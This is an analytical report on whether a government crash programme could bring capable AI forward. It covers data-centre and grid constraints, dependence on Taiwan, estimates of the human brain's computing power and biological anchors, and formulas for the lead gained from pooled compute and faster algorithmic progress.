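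Satellite data also show signs of delay at about 40% of AI data center sites, according to a SynMax analysis described in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved deny that they are behind schedule. Announced plans are also a poor baseline, since developers often propose more sites than they intend to build. A record of nearly 6 gigawatts opened in 2025, and Sightline expected more in 2026.

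Grid operators and utilities have limited some projects. The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings at Abilene for the time being, although Oracle's Larry Ellison had talked about as many as 20. Texas also paused grid approvals for data centres in 2026. In Ohio, the utility AEP had earlier stopped connecting new data centres because it couldn't build power infrastructure fast enough. These pauses do the least harm to developers that already have a connection, and Sightline found that companies with early power and equipment contracts were opening sites quickly.

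Public opposition is harder to overcome with money. Many communities blame data centres for rising electricity bills, and Axios reported growing anger ahead of the November 2026 elections. Companies can move a project to a friendlier town, and a government can overrule a town's objections, but the government would then be blamed for the bills.

The bottleneck differs from buyer to buyer. A company with no grid connection is short of power, while one with a finished building is probably waiting for chips or memory. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, told Fortune (2026) that access to power was probably the biggest obstacle to American data centres, or at least among the top five. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the leading labs.

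### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's, and most of its advanced fabs are in Taiwan. Its Arizona fab started making Nvidia's AI processors in 2025, but at first they had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. New equipment isn't quickly shifting chip production from Taiwan to the United States. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026 and the United States for 13%, Tom's Hardware reports.

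A war could stop chip production in Taiwan without damaging any fabs, and a blockade might be enough. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, its main source of electricity. Its fabs also need a steady flow of foreign chemicals, spare parts and engineers. South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, depends on shipping through the same region.

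A blockade of Taiwan would make new spending on a crash programme nearly useless for years, because replacing TSMC's fabs there would take at least as long as building any other new fab. The stock of chips is growing so fast that the United States could have only a third to a half of the chips it had expected a year after a blockade began.

The chips already installed would keep working, and the United States could probably still pool them to attempt a run of the size that Berg and Ho describe. War would therefore make consolidation much more valuable, while a government that had relied on future purchases would have very little compute.

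### What a government could speed up

Faster permits and grid connections offer the quickest gains. A government can shorten reviews, let builders start before the paperwork is finished, and move its sites to the front of the queue for electricity. This could save a site many months or even years, but other users would have to wait. Rob Gramlich, a specialist in the power grid, told Fortune that data centres account for only about half of the growth in American electricity demand. Electric cars, heating and new factories make up the rest.

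Guaranteed demand works more slowly but could achieve more. Makers of memory, turbines and lithography machines hesitate to expand because their new factories could sit idle if the AI boom ended. A government can promise to buy their products in 2030 regardless of the market, which few companies would do. The promise would have to come early, because turbine and memory factories take years to raise output.

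A government that started a crash programme at the end of 2026 could not bring many more EUV machines or leading-edge fabs into use by the end of 2027. It could move production from phones to AI chips, expand packaging and get finished chips running sooner, but most of its chips would have to be ones that companies already owned or had on order. With a deadline of 2030 or later, it could also increase the total supply of leading-edge chips.

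## How much computing a human brain needs

There is no theory of how much computing general intelligence takes, so nobody can calculate whether a training run of 2e29 FLOP, the size Berg and Ho proposed, would produce the AI a government wanted. Many forecasters have used the human brain as a yardstick instead, because it is the one system that certainly does everything people can do. If they knew how much computing a brain does, they would know an amount that is enough for at least one design.

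Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed in *Power and Presence* that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, so he was willing to predict a date for them from the price of computers. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, was more cautious. The brain might use simple methods that anyone with enough hardware would soon copy, or algorithms so good that no realistic amount of hardware could make up for not having them. Grace thought the truth probably lay somewhere between, which would make the arrival of brain-scale hardware an unusually likely time for human-level AI, but not a guaranteed one.

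Estimates of the brain's computing cover three different quantities:

- **Running:** the FLOP/s a machine needs to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. This is what "brain-scale compute" means.
- **Training:** the total FLOP a machine needs to learn those tasks. A common starting point is the running figure multiplied by the number of seconds in a human lifetime.
- **Simulation:** the FLOP/s a machine needs to imitate the brain's cells, whether or not all that detail matters for intelligence.

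### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) he estimated that these programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina sends the brain about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Grace converts this to about 3e13 FLOP/s.

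The result depends heavily on the scaling factor. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would give only 1e12 instructions per second. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his earlier estimate, which used neuron counts, came to 1e13.

The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it adapts to changes in light and anticipates where a moving object is going. Neural networks that predict the behaviour of real retinal cells would need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But their designers weren't trying to make them efficient, so the networks may use far more arithmetic than they need.

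### Counting signals between neurons

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough study. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. His main method is to count the signals between neurons. A neuron "fires" by sending an electrical pulse to its synapses, the junctions where it connects to other neurons. The pulse raises or lowers each receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength.

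1. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses.
2. The average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. If adding the connection's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage takes one FLOP per signal, the total is 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s.
4. Learning, and calculations inside a neuron's branches, could raise the cost to about 100 FLOP per signal, or 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s in total.

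Several earlier estimates were higher because they assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith thinks this rate is far too high, partly because it would take too much energy. According to a calculation in one study he relies on, if neurons fired 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The brain's energy use also sets a rough upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3e-21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could do about 1e21 FLOP/s in 8-bit numbers. The limit isn't strict, because in theory a computer can do a lot of arithmetic while erasing very few bits, but most of the experts Carlsmith asked about it doubted that the brain comes close to it.

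AI Impacts took another approach, based on how quickly information moves around the brain. Computer scientists measure communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a machine follows connections in a large network. *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS. AI Impacts (2015) then assumes that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a few supercomputers, which gives 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s. This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how much arithmetic a synapse does. But the brain's ratio may be different, since evolution and computer designers face different constraints and the ratio varies even between computers.

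Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that the task requires more than 1e21 at less than 10%. These figures describe what would be enough, so a cleverer design might need much less. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but still couldn't simulate a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

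### Simulating the biology

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain's structure into a computer and running it. Emulation usually needs far more computing than matching the brain's abilities does, and the amount depends on how much biological detail the emulation must include.

| Estimate | What the computer does | FLOP/s |
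|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Runs efficient programs, scaled up from the retina | About 3e13 |
| Carlsmith | Reproduces the signals between neurons | 1e13–1e17 |
| AI Impacts | Matches the brain's communication | 9e15–3.4e17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulates simplified neurons that fire | 1e18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulates each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail | 1e22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Adds the chemistry inside cells | 1e25 |
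| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulates individual molecules | 1e43 |

Most of this range comes from estimating different quantities. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave 1e16 calculations per second for reproducing human intelligence and 1e19 for simulating one person's personality, which has to preserve more detail. Estimates of the same quantity still differ, mainly because they assume different firing rates and different amounts of arithmetic per signal. They also differ in whether the computer skips inactive synapses. A simulation that updates all 1e14 to 1e15 synapses a thousand times a second makes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, even though only about one synapse in a thousand or fewer receives a signal at any step.

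Participants at the roadmap's workshop thought emulation would probably need a level of detail between the 1e18 and 1e25 rows. A later experiment is consistent with the bottom of that range. In 2012 IBM researchers simulated 530 billion simplified neurons with more than 100 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a US Department of Energy supercomputer that ran at 1.6e16 FLOP/s on Linpack. Each second of simulated activity took about 1,500 seconds, so running in real time would have taken about 2.5e19 FLOP/s if the program had scaled perfectly. The network was as large as a brain but had no memories or skills, because nobody knew what strengths to give its connections.

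The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* updated the roadmap. One estimate based on it is that a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, or roughly 1e19 to 4e19 FLOP/s at the chips' 16-bit speed. A crash programme could easily afford that many, but it would have no human emulation to run on them. To build one, researchers would have to image a human brain finely enough to trace every synapse, which would take current electron microscopes about 190,000 machine-years. They would also have to learn how synapses change over hours and days, or the emulation couldn't form lasting memories. Max Schons, writing alongside the report, guessed that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s, with decades of uncertainty.

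### Europe's attempt

The European Union has paid for a large programme of this kind. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, said in a 2009 talk that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the EU chose his proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of two flagship research programmes, each with a planned budget of around €1 billion over ten years.

Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter in which they criticised the project's narrow approach and management and threatened to boycott it. After a mediation process, Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and it turned towards building shared tools for brain research. It ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million, around two-thirds of it from the EU. It had produced a detailed brain atlas and a data and computing platform called EBRAINS,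 but no simulated human brain.

The best-known simulation came from Markram's Blue Brain Project, which the Swiss government funded separately. In 2015 it simulated about 31,000 neurons from a tiny piece of rat brain, fewer than a millionth of the number in a human brain. More computing would have allowed a larger simulation but wouldn't have supplied the missing biology. Markram has said he would need 1e18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4e29 FLOP/s, 400 billion times as much, for one that follows molecules in real time. A government that budgeted for the first figure could have far too little computing if the second proved necessary.

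The Human Brain Project also paid for neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons and use little power because they work mainly when a neuron fires. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, linked a million simple processors by 2018. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, used analogue circuits that ran thousands of times faster than real neurons. DARPA funded a similar effort at IBM, which in 2014 produced TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that used about 70 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about 1.3% as many as a human brain has.

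No developer is known to have trained a frontier model on a neuromorphic machine. The standard training method makes many tiny adjustments to a network's connections, which works poorly when neurons can only fire or stay silent. AI software is also written for chips that multiply large grids of numbers. Neuromorphic computers could still save power in robots and sensors, but a crash programme that relied on them would be betting on both new hardware and new training methods, much as Japan's Fifth Generation project did.

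### What the estimates mean in chips

An H100 running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed does about 8e14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, so at his central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, one brain is worth slightly more than one H100. Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, so a 30-year lifetime takes

1e15 FLOP/s × 9.5e8 seconds ≈ 1e24 FLOP

This table gives the same calculation for the low and high ends of his range. It also shows how many lifetimes would fit into two actual training runs, and how many brains Colossus 2 could run at once with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

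| Brain's FLOP/s | H100s per brain | FLOP per lifetime | Lifetimes in GPT-4's training | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training | Brains on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 0.0125 | 9.5e21 | 2,200 | 53,000 | 120 million |
| 1e15 | 1.25 | 9.5e23 | 22 | 530 | 1.2 million |
| 1e17 | 125 | 9.5e25 | 0.2 | 5 | 12,000 |

Training runs have used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, even if the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s. If it runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, they passed the lifetime total by 2022, when Google trained its PaLM model with about 2.5e24 FLOP.

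Governments had brain-scale machines much earlier. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 1e13 FLOP/s in 2002, Roadrunner at Los Alamos passed 1e15 in 2008, and Summit at Oak Ridge passed 1e17 in 2018, all with more precise arithmetic than AI needs. In 1998, Moravec predicted that nobody would use such machines for AI, because it made no sense to use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. A state could have used them for AI anyway, but it would not have known what program to run.

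Memory makes the comparison less favourable to chips. If each synapse stores about one byte, a brain holds at least 1e14 bytes, while an H100 has 80 billion bytes of fast memory. Storing one brain would take at least 1,250 H100s, even if a single H100 could do the brain's arithmetic. Today's language models need much less memory, since the largest openly released ones have around a trillion or a few trillion parameters.

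Grace's prices also show how much the choice of estimate matters. In 2015 she calculated that brain-scale hardware cost $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate, $1,000 on Kurzweil's, and $100,000 for a simulation with simplified neurons. She expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, which would bring even the simulation down to $100 an hour by 2027. At the slower long-run rate of improvement, 32% a year, it would still cost about $4,000 an hour in late 2026.

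### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 draft report treated compute as a key bottleneck, according to Epoch AI. She made six biology-based estimates of training compute, called anchors, and gave each a probability.

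The lifetime anchor starts with the 1e24 FLOP calculated above, which Cotra raised by a factor of a thousand or more because early human inventions tend to be much less efficient than biology. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. Three of her other anchors, with a combined weight of 65%, assume a neural network that takes about as much computing to run as a brain but learns as inefficiently as the networks of 2020. They differ in how long the AI must work on a task before it gets feedback, from seconds to years. The median estimate is about 3e34 FLOP for the middle length and about 1e38 for the longest.

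Another anchor uses the amount of information in the human genome. The largest estimate, the evolution anchor, adds up the computing done by every animal brain in our evolutionary history. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains that Cotra assumed about 1e21 ancestors alive at any time, each with a brain about as powerful as a nematode worm's. Her total of 1e41 FLOP over roughly a billion years (3e16 seconds) is about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low.

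Cotra's middle estimate of 3e34 FLOP is 150,000 times the size of Berg and Ho's run. She expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two years, which would reduce it to about 4e33 FLOP by 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithms improve about fivefold a year. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen about 16,000-fold in six years, to 2e30 FLOP, or ten times Berg and Ho's run. Cotra had allowed for only about a thousandfold improvement in total by 2100. The comparison is shaky, because progress on today's benchmarks may not carry over to transformative AI, but it shows that the estimate depends at least as much on algorithms as on assumptions about the brain.

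### The price of a million lifetimes

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, took a different approach to training in an online discussion in 2015. He asked how many designs researchers would have to test before one worked, and what the tests would cost:

1. About 100 researchers had worked on image-recognition networks for 40 years, testing perhaps ten designs a year each. That made about 40,000 tests between the first simple networks and ones that worked well.
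2. General intelligence would be harder, so he multiplied by roughly 20 and rounded to a million tests.
3. Each test would train an AI for the equivalent of ten years of life.
4. An efficient brain-like network would need about 1e13 FLOP/s, or ten of the graphics processors (GPUs) of the time, at 1e12 FLOP/s each.
5. Running a GPU for a year cost about $1,000.

1,000,000 tests × 10 years × 10 GPUs × $1,000 = $100 billion

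The number of GPUs per brain was the least reliable part of the estimate. Cannell had also said that, with 2015 software, roughly 1,000 GPUs equalled one brain, and simply dividing the number of synapses in the brain by the number that fitted on a GPU gave about 15,000 GPUs.

| GPUs per brain | Total cost | Share of US GDP in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | 55% |
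| 15,000 | $150 trillion | 8 times |

A minister in 2015 had no way to tell whether matching a human brain took ten GPUs or 1,000. At ten GPUs per brain, a government could have afforded the programme, which would have cost $20 billion a year for five years. That is about 0.1% of US GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. But the programme would have needed 20 million GPUs running at once, when the world bought some tens of millions of graphics cards a year, most of them slower. At 1,000 GPUs per brain, it would have needed 2 billion.

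Cannell suspected that the world was already entering a hardware overhang, in which AI projects use far less compute than is available, so a large jump could happen at once. He noted that researchers usually found out quickly what a given size of network could do once they could afford to build it. That is a good reason to buy researchers bigger machines but a weaker one to buy a million tests. The 40,000 earlier tests happened one after another, and people learned from each. A government running them side by side would have had to choose most of the designs in advance, two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A test lasting ten years of life would also have had to run at more than twice normal speed to finish within five years.

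Cannell's entire $100 billion programme adds up to about 3e27 FLOP, about six times Grok 4's training run. Colossus 2 could run it in about a month at 40% of peak speed. The version with 1,000 GPUs per brain would take 3e29 FLOP, one and a half times Berg and Ho's run. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could do that in about ten months. The industry has therefore used the smaller amount of compute, though on fewer, larger runs than Cannell imagined, and it did so about a decade later and without a government programme.

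### After the yardstick

Grace argued in 2015 that if the world passed brain-scale hardware uneventfully, that would rule out the view that hardware is nearly all that matters. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the world reached that scale in 2008 with the Roadrunner supercomputer, which made no difference to AI. Passing the lifetime training figure was more eventful, as the models that came soon after, including GPT-4, wrote fluent text and working software and passed professional exams.

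Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do include solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, using a lot of computing for each problem. But today's models learn very differently from people. By the age of thirty a person has heard or read perhaps a few hundred million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion word fragments. Extra data and compute have partly made up for models being less efficient than the brain, and nobody knows how much more of the gap they can close.

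According to *Bio Anchors*, an essay on the debate, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Moravec went wrong by ignoring training. More broadly, he argues that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that studying one reveals little about the other. Similarly, an aeroplane doesn't burn as much energy per kilogram as a bird, and nobody designs aeroplanes by measuring birds. He also expects new methods to produce powerful AI with less computing than biological estimates imply.

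Carlsmith's figures partly survive this criticism because they are meant to show how much computing is enough, which would still be right if a better method needed less. The criticism is a bigger problem for Cotra's anchors, since she used them to predict when AI would arrive, and a method that needs less computing would make those predictions too late. Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, defends her report on points that need fewer assumptions, including that AI models would probably become comparable in size to the human brain for the first time within about a decade, and that even some of her most demanding estimates could become affordable this century.

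The evolution anchor isn't a safe upper limit, though people sometimes treat it as one. It counts the computing in animals' brains but leaves out the world they lived in. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution in a computer would also have to simulate weather, food and predators, which could take far more computing than the brains.

Estimates of the brain's computing power run from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, a range that seems to rule out almost nothing. This may be the most practical objection to using them. The uncertainty matters less within the range Carlsmith found plausible, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, because training compute is growing so fast. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s moves the date at which a training run matches a brain's lifetime of computing by 1.4 years. The whole plausible range covers less than six years of growth, and by July 2025 Grok 4's training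 had used more than a lifetime's compute even at the top of that range. A government starting a crash programme now can't use the lifetime figure as a target, because ordinary commercial training runs have already passed it.

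## How much sooner capable AI would arrive

The brain gives a government no useful target, but it can still measure its lead over the market. Suppose the largest private training run grows g-fold every year, and a programme carries out a run m times larger than the market can manage today. The market catches up after t years, when g^t = m. Taking logarithms gives the time gained:

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

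| Size of the programme's run compared with the market's | Time gained if private compute grows fivefold a year | Time gained if it grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 25 times | 2.0 years | 4.6 years |

The first row is the middle of Berg and Ho's estimate for consolidation. The run in the last row needs more than five times the compute of the run in the first, but gains only about twice as much time.

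The time saved depends as much on how fast private training compute grows as on the size of the jump, and that growth may not stay at fivefold a year. When OpenAI's total compute was growing only 2.2-fold a year, Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold for just another year or two, because developers could sustain that pace only by giving the runs a larger share of their chips.

A crash programme brings capable AI forward by more when private growth in compute is slowing, but only if the cause is a lack of money. A shortage of chips or electricity would hold back the government too.

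The two-year lead that Berg and Ho claim also depends on the assumed growth rate. Their run of 2e29 FLOP is 400 times larger than Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute grew fourfold a year from there, as an earlier Epoch AI report assumed, the market would reach 2e29 around the end of 2029, two years after the programme. At fivefold growth it would reach that size in spring 2029, a lead of about 1.3 years.

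### Why a lead in compute is worth less in capability

The market doesn't have to match the programme's compute to match its model. While private companies are catching up, their algorithms improve too, so they can reach the same capability with a smaller run. If better algorithms multiply the value of each FLOP by a every year, effective compute grows by g × a, and the time gained is

t = ln(m) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

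If a crash programme trained a model with 25 times the compute of the market's runs, it would have a two-year lead in compute, assuming the market's compute grows fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the lead in capability would be 1.2 years. By then, the market's runs would be 6.8 times larger and its algorithms 3.7 times better, which together make up the 25-fold difference.

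Estimates of a vary a lot. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several, from threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. This table assumes that private compute grows fivefold a year:

| Size of run | Algorithms don't improve | Threefold a year | Fivefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
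| 4.5 times | 0.9 years | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 25 times | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Benchmark scores provide a rough check on the formula. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times the compute scores about 15 points higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The best score has been rising 14 points a year, so a tenfold increase is worth about one year of progress, and a 25-fold increase about a year and a half. These estimates are a little higher than the formula's results for threefold progress, but the comparison is loose because much of the recent progress came from reasoning training.

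The formula could also understate the lead. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, says that better algorithms may do more to make existing capabilities cheaper than to create new ones. If so, private companies would take longer to catch up with a model ahead of the frontier.

Some algorithms also need a large run before they help much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that pretraining methods have improved more at large scales than at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

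capability = min(A, T) × T

If algorithms are already ahead of compute, capability equals T². Better algorithms then add nothing until compute grows, and a two-year lead in compute gives a two-year lead in capability. Real progress is probably somewhere in between, since Gundlach's team also finds gains at small scales, about 1.5 times a year compared with 2.5 times at the frontier.

### Whether more compute produces better algorithms

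A programme could also use its extra chips to improve algorithms faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the compute available for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. If E is experiment compute, the rate of improvement is proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β measures how much harder ideas become to find and λ how much extra experiments help. Over time, A then grows in proportion to E^(λ/β), so algorithms depend entirely on past experiments. A programme with 25 times the market's compute for both experiments and its final run would end up two years ahead in algorithms as well, and two years ahead in capability. Whitfill and colleagues think algorithms adjust within months when compute is growing this fast.

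Their evidence doesn't test that assumption. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that the length of tasks a model could do increased fairly predictably with its size. This supports a steady link between compute and capability when algorithms stay the same, but doesn't show where better algorithms come from.

Under these assumptions, a 25-fold increase in compute would bring capable AI forward by about 1.2 years if algorithmic progress doesn't respond to compute at all, and by two years if it responds fully. The size of the response depends on how well compute can substitute for researchers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of researchers with more compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much more of the other can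 help, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, so a large increase in compute per employee would suggest that compute and employees are good substitutes. The paper's first model gives σ = 2.58, meaning that they are good substitutes.

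Their second model counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. As models get bigger, each experiment costs more, so cheaper chips don't necessarily buy more experiments. This model gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

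A simple example shows the difference this makes to a government. Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight in research, and the government provides ten times the compute without adding any researchers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (first model) | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 0 (close to the second model) | None |

In the second model, a programme that made both its final run and its research compute ten times larger could do the same number of frontier experiments as before.

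Neither estimate is reliable enough to determine which of these outcomes to expect. They come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute costs differently, their first model gave 0.89, just below the threshold for substitutes. They also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends only on changes in headcount and prices. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, almost the reverse of Whitfill and Wu's assumption.

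Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They also ask whether better models could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. They calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% per point over the previous 16 points, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

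If they are right, a programme's better model would help its researchers, but the lead wouldn't keep growing by itself. Above 15%, even a short head start could grow. Two of the paper's economists, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### What extra chips can't speed up

Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a fifth of a research project has to happen in sequence, ten times the compute makes the whole project only 3.6 times faster:

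1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

No amount of compute could make AI development more than five times faster. Parallel work also produces less than it seems to, because several teams may make the same discovery. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of automated AI research, accounts for this duplication but not for shortages of compute for experiments.

A programme that had used 90% of its R&D compute for experiments could make one final run ten times larger by moving all of that compute into it. The resulting 1.4-year compute lead would be a one-time gain, and the programme's algorithms would fall behind those of any company that kept experimenting.

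Researchers are also hard to add quickly. Frontier developers have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Merging companies wouldn't create new researchers, but it could end duplicated work and give everyone each company's best methods. The time-gained formula leaves out this benefit, which might matter as much as the pooled chips.

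Data could hold a programme back too. Developers have improved pretraining by filtering out poor text, but they can gain from that only once. To train models to carry out long tasks, skilled people must create new exercises and reliable ways to mark the answers. A government might have useful data of its own, perhaps from its laboratories, but would first have to clean it and clear it for use. Ho and colleagues are less worried, because they find that most algorithmic progress reduces the amount of data a model needs.

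There is little direct evidence on how much secrecy and reorganisation would slow a programme. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released its first Gemini model that December, but nobody knows when the model would have come out without the merger. Consolidation would advance capability by about half a year if algorithms improve three- to fivefold a year, so a merger that disrupted work for six months could cancel the gain. Secrecy could slow a programme by stopping teams from learning from one another. The Manhattan Project kept most workers ignorant of what others were doing, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, insisted that its scientists discuss their work freely.

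### Spending sooner or growing faster

A crash programme can make a run larger this year, or it can make compute grow faster every year afterwards. A one-off increase gives a fixed lead. An increase in the growth rate from g to h gives a lead that keeps widening, and after t years it is

t × (ln(h) / ln(g) − 1)

Raising compute growth from fivefold to sevenfold a year would bring capable AI forward by only about two and a half months for each year the faster growth lasts. At that rate, it would take nearly ten years to match the gain from an immediate 25-fold increase. A government that wants capable AI soon will therefore prefer the one-off increase, though new chip factories and power plants would do more for growth in the 2030s.

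The difference between a one-time setback and slower progress is much larger for distant goals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tracks AI's "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the paper came out, the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Halving the time horizon would have delayed AI that could do a month's work by 0.6 years, while slowing the doubling time to about 14 months would have delayed it by 4.8 years.

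Preventing a slowdown in compute growth may matter more than a sudden jump in compute. OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, showed its compute growing more slowly after about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this would delay AI with a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. The delay rises to seven years if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time. Their calculation assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute. If it can, the slowdown would matter less.

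A one-off increase also uses up money that would have paid for later growth. Suppose a country will never spend more than 20 times what it spends now on its largest training run. Without a programme, spending doubles every two years. The programme raises it tenfold at once, and it then keeps doubling every two years until it reaches the ceiling. Chips improve 32% a year, and algorithms don't change:

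| Compute needed for a capability | Time to get there without the programme | Time with the programme | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times today's largest run | 4.8 years | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 times | 7.4 years | 5.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 14.1 years | 14.1 years | None |

The programme hits the spending ceiling after two years, and its compute then grows only as fast as chips improve. Private spending hits the same ceiling after 8.6 years, and the programme's lead is then gone. The programme could still help with more distant goals if it led to better algorithms, or if its early results persuaded people to raise the ceiling.

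### Government spending in forecasting models

Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates how much compute transformative AI would need, includes a ceiling on spending. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that Cotra assumed $1 billion of compute for the largest run in 2025, with spending doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that, it would grow only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year. She cited projects such as the Manhattan Project to justify the ceiling. Her model uses government programmes to help set the limit on spending, but doesn't include a sudden jump towards it caused by them.

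If the hardware for Berg and Ho's run loses its value evenly over four years, using it for 100 days costs about $40 billion. Spending in Cotra's model wouldn't reach that level until about 2036, so a programme in 2027 would bring spending forward by about nine years. It would bring the capability forward by much less, because chips and algorithms would have had nine fewer years to improve.

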